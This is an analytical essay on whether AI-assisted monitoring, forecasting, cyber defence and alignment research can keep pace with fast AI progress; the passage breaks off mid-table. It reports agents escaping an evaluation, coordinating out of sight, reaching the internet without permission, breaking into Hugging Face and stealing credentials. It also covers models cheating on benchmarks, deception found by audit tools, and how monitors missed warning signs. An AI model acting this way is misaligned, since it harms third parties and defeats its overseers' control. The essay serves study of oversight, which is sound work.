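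The company reduced overall delays partly by letting automated reviewers approve many changes, so fewer pull requests went through careful human review, which remained slower than before. Merged code wasn't reversed more often, so perhaps much of the old reviewing had been unnecessary. But He and colleagues caution that such short-term measures miss some defects and any decline in how easy the code is to maintain. Similarly, a regulator that skipped consultation might not notice the resulting problems for a year.

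A much larger study also found that the gains shrink between first draft and finished product. The working paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with Microsoft's data on their use of AI. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Across three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, coding activity rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps multiplied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

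Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat exaggerates the gap. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's MIT Sloan article on the study, reports that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the unsupervised agents, because those agents can't release software directly. The two earlier generations raised coding activity by about 140%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 30%, though the gap is still large.

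Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If 1% more code, with human effort unchanged, at first raised the next stage's output by 0.5%, then in their model even an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by only 26%. The model also implies that a modest tool near the end of a process can do more for the final product than a powerful one near the beginning.

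These studies measure how much software people finish, and only He and colleagues measured delay. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their numbers may not carry over to other fields. Still, there's a similar case in cyber defence. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that the bottleneck has already moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough.

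### Could AI shorten the slow steps too?

AI could also move into the later steps. Demirer himself expects this in software, and Eastwood says managers could use AI to reduce red tape around approvals. In the worked example, if AI also halved the time for consultation and authorisation, the response would take 9.9 months. Even with a two-month doubling time, the lag would then be about five doublings, less than the original six.

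*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes how AI might do this for negotiations. Rivals often fail to agree because a good bargain would require them to reveal secrets that weaken their position. AI delegates could share those secrets with one another, report only the final deal, and forget everything else. AI brokers could also find bargains that human diplomats are too busy to look for.

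Yet MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would remove the delay. They write that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, that even superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed this up much, and that many institutions work to rigid schedules. They compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which technology moves at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help people use that time better, but people would still have little of it.

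Experiments with AI peer review of academic papers give some idea of how far AI can replace the people consulted. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which drew on 45 expert scientists, a panel of three AI reviewers picked out 83% of the same parts of a paper as a human panel, but made the same specific criticism only about 46% of the time. Most of the points that only AI raised were correct, but AI reviewers repeated one another far more than humans did, so adding AI reviewers would bring in fewer new objections than adding people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% said that a review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

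An agency could use AI to predict many of the objections to a draft before publishing it, which might save a round of revision. It would still have to ask the people affected, because the AI would miss some of their objections and because they may have a right to be heard. AI can summarise ten thousand comments in an afternoon, but people still need weeks to learn of the proposal and decide what they think.

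Whether officials can keep pace depends on how much of the slow steps is processing text and how much is waiting for people to decide. Suppose a third of the 12 months of consultation and authorisation is reading and summarising, and AI does that third ten times faster. Together with the faster first three steps, this shortens the response to 12.3 months. With D at two months, the lag is a little over six doublings, almost exactly what it was at the start. The officials would keep pace only if the share were somewhat larger than a third.

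### Rules agreed in advance

Another way to respond faster is to do the slow steps before the danger appears. Lawmakers could draft, consult on and vote on a rule now, and have it take effect automatically if a measurement crosses a certain line.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want an agreed trigger point to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Their example is the point when AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers. They argue that when each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening, so it helps to choose the threshold beforehand. This problem is specific to continuous takeoff, since a sudden leap would be obvious to everyone. They also suggest "if... then" agreements on the use of resources in space, which could take effect only once an intelligence explosion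 has begun.

In the worked example, a trigger leaves only detection, analysis and enforcement to do after the first sign. Those steps take nine months without AI, compared with 15.9 months for a response that uses AI but has no trigger. The trigger also raises the share of the response time that AI can shorten from three-eighths to two-thirds, the part spent on detection and analysis. If AI does those two steps ten times faster, the response takes 3.6 months, so fewer than two doublings pass even when D is two months. Enforcement takes three of those months, and developers could shorten it by building the required tests before the trigger fires.

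Officials still have to spend 15 months drafting, consulting and authorising, but they have to do it earlier, for a danger they can only imagine, and again whenever the rule needs updating. With D at four months, an update that took 15 months would be nearly four doublings old when it came into force. A trigger therefore works best for dangers that people can describe well in advance, such as a model that helps to make a known class of weapon. It would have been hard to write a trigger for the altered test before anyone had seen a model behave that way.

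Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but also that humans were still better at choosing goals and that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A company that wanted to avoid the rule could argue for years that half of its researchers' labour had not yet been automated. A trigger tied to METR's task horizon would be clearer, but if lawmakers had set it at 40 hours, nobody could have measured it reliably, because the task set doesn't give dependable results above 16 hours.

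False alarms matter more when no official has to approve the response. At the software company, a mistaken automatic approval let through a bug that someone could fix later. A false alarm that automatically halts the training of a frontier model could cost its developer a great deal of money, and after one or two of these a government might well suspend the trigger. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by making the automatic measure mild and temporary, for instance a requirement to run extra tests and report the results within a month.

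Lawmakers could also use the trigger to slow development. Doubling D reduces the lag, counted in doublings, as much as halving L. If a trigger limited the growth of computing power so that capability doubled every four months instead of every two, lawmakers could spend the usual 15 months on a permanent rule while fewer than four doublings passed, instead of seven and a half. Scientific American reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, so that society and alignment research can keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour slowing the most rapid phase, but they think regulation would probably need international agreement to do it. Without an agreement, regulation could give an advantage to the countries that ignored it.

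## Whether protective uses of AI arrive before dangerous ones

The worked example assumes that good tools exist by the time officials need them. This assumption, the order premise, could fail even if a government were eager to use AI. For example, if models could forge evidence a year before they could detect forgeries, officials would have no AI detection tools during that year.

### The sweet spot

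Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the zone of capability in which frontier models can radically improve safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, if people can get them to do that work, but any attempt by the models to disempower humanity would have at most a trivial chance of success against the countermeasures in place.

Both conditions depend partly on what people do. Better computer security and closer monitoring for rogue AI widen the sweet spot because they limit a model's options without making it less useful. AI can help develop these protections. There may also be more than one sweet spot. Carlsmith suggests that a model might be able to help rivals coordinate before it is capable enough for alignment research.

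He thinks it's unclear whether anyone will benefit from this zone. It may not exist, because models may be able to take over by the time they can help enormously, or even sooner. It may also be too brief. If two doublings of capability separate the useful model from the dangerous one, people have eight months if capability doubles every four months, but only two if it doubles every month. Or people may have plenty of time and still fail to get good work out of the models, perhaps because they can't tell sound safety research from plausible nonsense.

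Carlsmith also takes seriously an objection he calls "dangerous rogue options", which is that any AI capable and empowered enough to help could also disempower humanity. Developers would therefore need to achieve a good deal of alignment before they could use it safely. A model has few ways to do harm while checking forecasts on an isolated computer, but many if it has permission to repair a national power grid. Giving AI the access it needs for protective work can therefore create the danger. In the extreme case that Planned Obsolescence describes, every army depends on AI to defend it against other armies' AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments.

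If developers and governments will tolerate only a limited amount of delay, the sweet spot looks like the best time to pause, because AI systems are less able to help before it and could take over after it. But Carlsmith isn't sure that the amount is limited. Early restraint might make later restraint easier by building coalitions and inspection systems, and he thinks people are right to doubt anyone who promises to race ahead until the danger is close and then slow down.

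### Smooth curves in the wrong order

In a continuous takeoff, every dangerous system has a slightly weaker predecessor, but that predecessor may not be good at the protective task, because different abilities can improve on different schedules. Suppose attackers need a ten-hour task horizon at finding flaws in software, and defenders need a ten-hour horizon at repairing them without breaking anything. If both horizons double smoothly every four months but the repair horizon starts at a quarter of the length of the flaw-finding horizon, defenders reach ten hours eight months after attackers do.

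Carlsmith calls one version of this problem "uneven capability arrival". The abilities that safety work needs might arrive much later than the abilities that automate capabilities research, which would give the capabilities feedback loop a long head start. This seems likely wherever protective work is hard to grade, because models are easiest to train on tasks with clear scores. Forecasting is a hopeful exception because, as Carlsmith points out, it provides concrete, numerical feedback for both training a model and judging its work.

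The usual reply, made by Forethought, is that targeted work can make a protective ability arrive sooner. Gaining six months in the example above would cut the defenders' wait from eight months to two, but an ability that was three years behind would still arrive two and a half years late.

### The simulated attacks

Cyber security is a good test case because finding a flaw is the first step of both an attack and a repair. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a set of serious vulnerabilities, the model also discovered and exploited two previously unknown ones, which the company began disclosing to the software's maintainers. Whether this ability led to an attack or a repair depended on who had the model and how they used it.

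The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such abilities on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second. It completed two of ten runs according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, though AISI later put the figure at three. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July two newer models were nearly completing the whole simulation.

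| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | | nearly all 32 steps |

AISI tracks the trend with an 80% task horizon on a separate set of shorter tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and that leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If defenders needed a year to respond, the horizon would grow nearly threefold in that time at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially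 exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend, partly because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI also caps computing effort, which makes results comparable but understates what the models can do.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

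Smooth improvement in a model can produce what looks like a sudden jump from no successful attacks to nothing but successes. An attack that needs 32 steps succeeds about 3% of the time if the model has a 90% chance at each step, and about 72% of the time if it has a 99% chance. AISI counts completed steps as well as completed attacks, which gives some warning of a danger that would otherwise seem to arrive suddenly.

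Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the December test easier for the attacker: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found that the model's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. The model was also hardly better at evasion than its predecessor, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51%.

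However, real networks are often easier targets. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

### Finding flaws and closing them

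Defenders can use these models too. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform. Anthropic's Project Glasswing suggests that AI is already very good at finding flaws. Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and release it, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

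Haigh advises organisations to patch within hours, not days, but the NCSC's annual report gives reason to doubt that most do. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames "years of technical debt" and a failure to put even basic protections in place. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

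Recent attacks fit that description. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that the weaknesses they exploited weren't new and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Defensive AI that arrived a few months earlier would have done little for an organisation that hadn't fixed weaknesses it already knew about. In cyber security, then, the premise that protective uses arrive first looks fairly sound for finding flaws, but less so for getting protection to the organisations that need it.

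Developers restrict access to their most cyber-capable models, which gives chosen defenders a head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated its length in July by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. The open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Once someone publishes such a model, nobody can recall the copies, and users can strip out its safeguards. Four months is long enough to ship many software updates but much shorter than the 24-month response in the worked example.

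Sceptics have some evidence that a dangerous ability doesn't immediately cause damage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that the release of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, led to no catastrophe. Perhaps defenders made good use of their time, safeguards worked, or attackers were slow to adopt the model. Only the first explanation would support the premise that protective uses arrive before dangerous ones.

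### When both sides spend more

Even if attackers and defenders got the same AI on the same day, the balance between them could shift as they used more of it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and attacks on software flaws. In both models, when both sides invest more, attackers benefit if investment is low and defenders benefit once it is high enough.

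For example, suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have probability p of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The attacker can use only flaws the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is 20 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
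| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

When attackers and defenders both search badly, extra effort mostly turns up flaws that only one side knows about, but when both search almost perfectly, they find the same flaws and the defender closes them. The period in between could be long and unpleasant. During it, defenders face the "many-to-one" problem, in which a defender must secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one. If each side independently has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 flaws, the defender closes 18 on average, and the attacker still has a way in 85% of the time.

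The good outcome in the last row also depends on the defender closing every flaw it finds. If both sides found 99% of the flaws but the defender was in time to close only 80% of those it found, about four usable flaws would remain instead of 0.2.

Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), draws a harsher conclusion from AISI's finding that models do better with more computing. He argues that defenders must spend more on discovering exploits than attackers will spend on exploiting them. In the example, though, equal effort is enough once the search is nearly exhaustive. Defenders can also search before they release a program, with full access to its code, and one repair can protect every customer. But each new version may bring new flaws, and AI is helping programmers write far more code.

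The many-to-one problem can also work against attackers, because a long attack has to go unnoticed at every step and a defender may need to notice only one. If each of 32 steps carried a 5% chance of detection, an attacker would go undetected about 19% of the time. Nobody was monitoring AISI's ranges, so they measured the attackers' abilities without this disadvantage.

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), otto.barten and Martin argue that a defensive AI has to obey the law, so it can't copy itself onto other people's servers or enter a network without permission, while a hostile AI can. Defenders might, however, have more money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. They hope that many imperfect layers of defence could add up to a strong one, but if a hostile AI could take over by winning in a single domain, successful defence in the others wouldn't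 help.

### Where protection has to be built

Protective AI helps only once the protection is in place. A vendor can send a software fix for a web browser flaw to most users within days, so protective AI that arrived at the same time as the dangerous kind might be just early enough there. But if protection takes a year to build, protective AI has to arrive a year sooner, and the few months that targeted work might gain would not be enough.

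AI could help design vaccines, and Carlsmith also lists cheap diagnostic tests, disease surveillance and protective equipment among the countermeasures it could improve. But a model that designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The company settled the design two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine only in December, after clinical trials. AI might also shorten trials and improve factories, but volunteers would still need time to develop immunity, and health workers would still have to reach people.

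AI is lowering some barriers to dangerous uses. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure as those using only the internet. Protocols are only part of such work, and this result doesn't show that a novice could cause an outbreak. But advice can spread as fast as software, and vaccines and masks take longer to reach people because they have to be physically transported.

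Some cyber defence has the same problem. Energy companies still run old control systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, and engineers may be unable to patch them or add modern security. The NCSC advises replacing internet-facing systems that nobody can patch, scan or monitor, or taking them offline. Even if an AI model found every flaw in such a system in an afternoon, the company would still have to order new equipment and send engineers to install it.

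## Using AI to watch trends, forecast and detect incidents

An energy company that needs a year to replace its control systems needs a year's warning. The worked example assumed that AI could make detection and analysis ten times faster. That speedup requires the quality premise to hold for monitoring. AI tools already read records of how people use models, test new models for bad behaviour and make forecasts.

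### Reading usage records

Developers have the best evidence of how people use AI, because the conversations pass through their servers, but few users would want an employee to read theirs. Anthropic's Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") tries to show the patterns without exposing the people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, describes how it works:

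1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of, for example, what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
2. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarises each one.
3. It drops clusters that contain too few conversations or users, for instance fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model grades each remaining summary for privacy, from 1 (it contains names or locations) to 5 (it contains only general details).

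*Clio* (2024), which introduced the system, reports that this combination of AI redaction and strict thresholds protects privacy while still producing useful insights. But the final check also relies on a language model, so it could miss identifying details.

The threshold also hides rare events. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a new kind of misuse, a sample of a million contains about ten, and Clio drops the cluster. An analyst would need a sample of about five million to see the misuse. Clio is therefore better at showing that a known use is spreading than at catching the first case of something new, such as the altered test, which would have been a single log entry.

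### Testing models for bad behaviour

Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool released in October 2025, tests models for problems before users encounter them. A researcher chooses a behaviour to investigate, such as whether a model lies to its employer. An automated agent then sets up a scenario with simulated users and tools and talks to the target model over many turns. A judge model scores the transcripts and summarises the results. Anthropic says researchers can test an idea in minutes with Petri, whereas by hand they often have to build the environment, run the model, read the transcripts and combine the results.

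Holguin (2025), in *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool*, reports Petri's first results, from 14 models and 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest rates of problematic behaviour, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 were more deceptive. Some models reported harmless actions as wrongdoing because cues in the scenario suggested a scandal.

That last result also points to a possible weakness in the method, because a model that responds to the conventions of a story may behave differently in real use. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* notes that judge models may be biased and that the testing agent may accidentally reveal that the conversation is a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognize them as tests.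 Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, since its own model did well on a test it had built. It has since handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that others will see the results as neutral.

*Automated alignment evaluations have a place*, a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests running Petri early to reject obviously broken models, but not substituting it for human judgement. One reason for caution is that Petri explores the situations researchers think to give it. The most serious public incident of 2026 involved over a thousand agents that found one another on a live system, and writing that scenario beforehand would have taken unusual foresight.

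### Forecasting

An AI forecaster starts with a question that has a definite answer and a deadline, such as whether a country will pass a certain law by June. It searches for relevant news, writes reasons for and against, and gives a probability. Developers often run it many times and average the probabilities, which cancels out some of the errors.

Once the deadline passes, anyone can score the forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

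For the first time, an AI has won a seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus, against strong human competition. But a single tournament is a small sample, and all its questions have to resolve within a few months. Officials would want to know about dangers that are further off and harder to define.

Even so, AI would not have to be very accurate to match human forecasters on this subject. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025. AISI's prediction about its Zero Energy network was also too cautious.

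AI forecasters may repeat this mistake because they learn largely from text by people who made it. They also get little feedback on long-range questions. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold before anyone can score a two-year forecast, and by then the forecaster is obsolete. Short-range questions about AI, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by next month, would give faster feedback.

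### The limit of the task horizon

Forecasters also need a measure to extrapolate, and METR's task horizon has become a poor one for the strongest models of 2026. METR can measure a model's horizon only if it has tasks that the model often fails, and few tasks in its January set would take a person more than 16 hours. Once a model completes most of those long tasks, its 50% horizon is longer than the longest tasks, and METR has to guess how much longer.

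A simplified example shows how unstable the estimate becomes. Suppose a model's odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, and METR has ten tasks of 16 hours. If the model solves eight, its odds are 4 to 1, so they would be even on a task four times as long, and the estimated horizon is 64 hours. If it solves nine, its odds are 9 to 1 and the estimate is 144 hours, so solving one more task more than doubles the estimate.

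Cheating makes this worse. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depends on how it scores runs in which the model exploited the test instead of doing the task. Imagine that, on the same ten tasks, a model solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two:

| How the three cheating runs count | Success rate at 16 hours | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 50% | 16 hours |
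| Left out | 71% | 40 hours |
| As successes | 80% | 64 hours |

The first row might suit someone who wants to know what the model can do unsupervised, because a cheating run produces no useful work. But it counts a clever cheat as a lack of ability, which someone worried about what a determined model could do might not want. The gap between 16 and 64 hours is two doublings, or eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR's longer and more open-ended tasks should raise the ceiling, but longer tasks also give a model more chances to cheat.

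### The Hugging Face attack, day by day

GPT-5.6 Sol also played a minor part in the best-documented test of real monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

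| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for others on a shared internal service, the start of the first message board | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | At about this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
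| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, which crashed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and started new message boards | OpenAI had resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
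| 19 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC; responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

OpenAI took 55 days to go from the first forbidden internet access that staff noticed to the first containment measures aimed at the attack. With a doubling time of four months, that is less than half a doubling, so OpenAI looks quick by the measure that matters for legislation. But the main attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days, so for an incident like this, monitoring has to be fast compared with the agents, and it doesn't matter much how soon the next generation of models arrives.

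Even the response on 19 July was slow by that standard. It took about five and a half hours, during which agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The alert that started the response came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and it was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI rather than the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its agents' role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because someone had used them in the attack.

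### What AI monitoring added

AI was more useful to the victim. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models sorting its security data found the connected signals that revealed the break-in. AI agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the timeline and worked out which credentials the attackers had touched. By the company's own estimate, this took hours instead of the usual days, which would be roughly the tenfold speed-up in the worked example.

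Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the logs because they were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, running on its own machines. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

Better software alone might not have stopped OpenAI from missing early signs of the Hugging Face breach. Its security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the staff who investigated let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance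 of the message board in early July.

Frequent false alarms can make staff more likely to dismiss a real one. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and 20 are doing something dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 18 true alarms and about 200 false ones. About one alarm in twelve is real, so staff who dismiss every alarm will usually be right.

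The OpenAI monitors best suited to detecting the incident were AI systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, for signs of cheating or sabotage. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the company's acknowledgement that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI says the version it uses now would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

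That claim is plausible but untested, because OpenAI made it after studying the attack. An extra day would help only if whoever answered the alert stopped the run, which nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI therefore now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes, and it expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often over part of a training run, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Serious unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. Anyone plotting either trend at the time would have had a warning before the evaluation began.

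However, watching one agent at a time may not be enough. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* worries that no single transcript will show that agents are coordinating, and that staff who oversee hundreds of agents will see only summaries of summaries.

The outside investigators had a similar problem. They spent six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 very long transcripts and roughly $400,000 of computing credits. Wijk and colleagues say a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI. But the AI made mistakes that the investigators took a while to notice. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, so it may have made their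 deception sound more innocent than it was.

### Alarms that other people can see

Cotra argues that an alarm needs public evidence and common knowledge. Public evidence lets people outside the company check the claim. Common knowledge means that people know others have seen the evidence, and that those others know this too. A regulator who has read a confidential report may hesitate to act if legislators have heard nothing. A company that privately agrees the danger is real may keep racing because it can't tell whether its rivals agree.

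The attack became public largely because it had an outside victim. Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into only OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have depended on the company to tell them. Officials also could not investigate until they knew about the attack. In the second half of August, about five weeks after the disclosure, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

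Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and isn't sure there will be another as clear. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have hidden their work from people if they had tried. Companies could also play down what they find. She expects agents to be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within about six months of the attack, which would leave outsiders much less to see.

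Public evidence may not be enough to produce agreement. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow progress can explain away predictions of fast progress by pointing to expected revolutions that never showed up in the growth figures, while those who expect fast progress can say that sceptics always assume there will be some bottleneck. She thinks measuring how AI affects real work would help more than further argument. METR's first randomised trial with software developers found that AI slowed them down, which surprised many people at the time. Cotra didn't expect that result to last, but she was glad someone had started to collect the data.

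METR wants incident reporting to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log cases of agent misbehavior and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. The investigators didn't examine the earlier warning signs from training, the later break-ins at OpenAI or the quality of the company's own response, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of why people who saw the signs in May and June didn't act on them.

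## Automated alignment research and how far it has got

Once people have noticed a failure such as the altered test, they still have to find its cause and a way to train the model out of it. Carlsmith's safety feedback loop works only if AI does much of this alignment research well.

Research has roughly four parts: ideas, experiments, interpretation and judgement. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model alters tests because its training rewarded it for passing them without checking how. To test this, she writes new training data, trains a copy of the model on it and counts how often the copy cheats. Then she interprets the count, since a low one could mean that the copy has stopped cheating or that it now cheats in a way she isn't counting. Throughout, she needs judgement to decide which problem deserves a month of work, whether a disappointing result means a bad idea or too small an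 experiment, and when to give up.

By the summer of 2026, AI could run experiments with very little help and come up with reasonable ideas. It was much weaker at interpretation and judgement unless someone had already reduced them to a score. Two studies from that summer show this contrast clearly because both relied mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Ten failures with a score attached

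Anthropic's August study followed months of related work. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced particular safety failures with minimal human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) then reported that agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave their agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix, one at a time.

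| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it "knows" is false |
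| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
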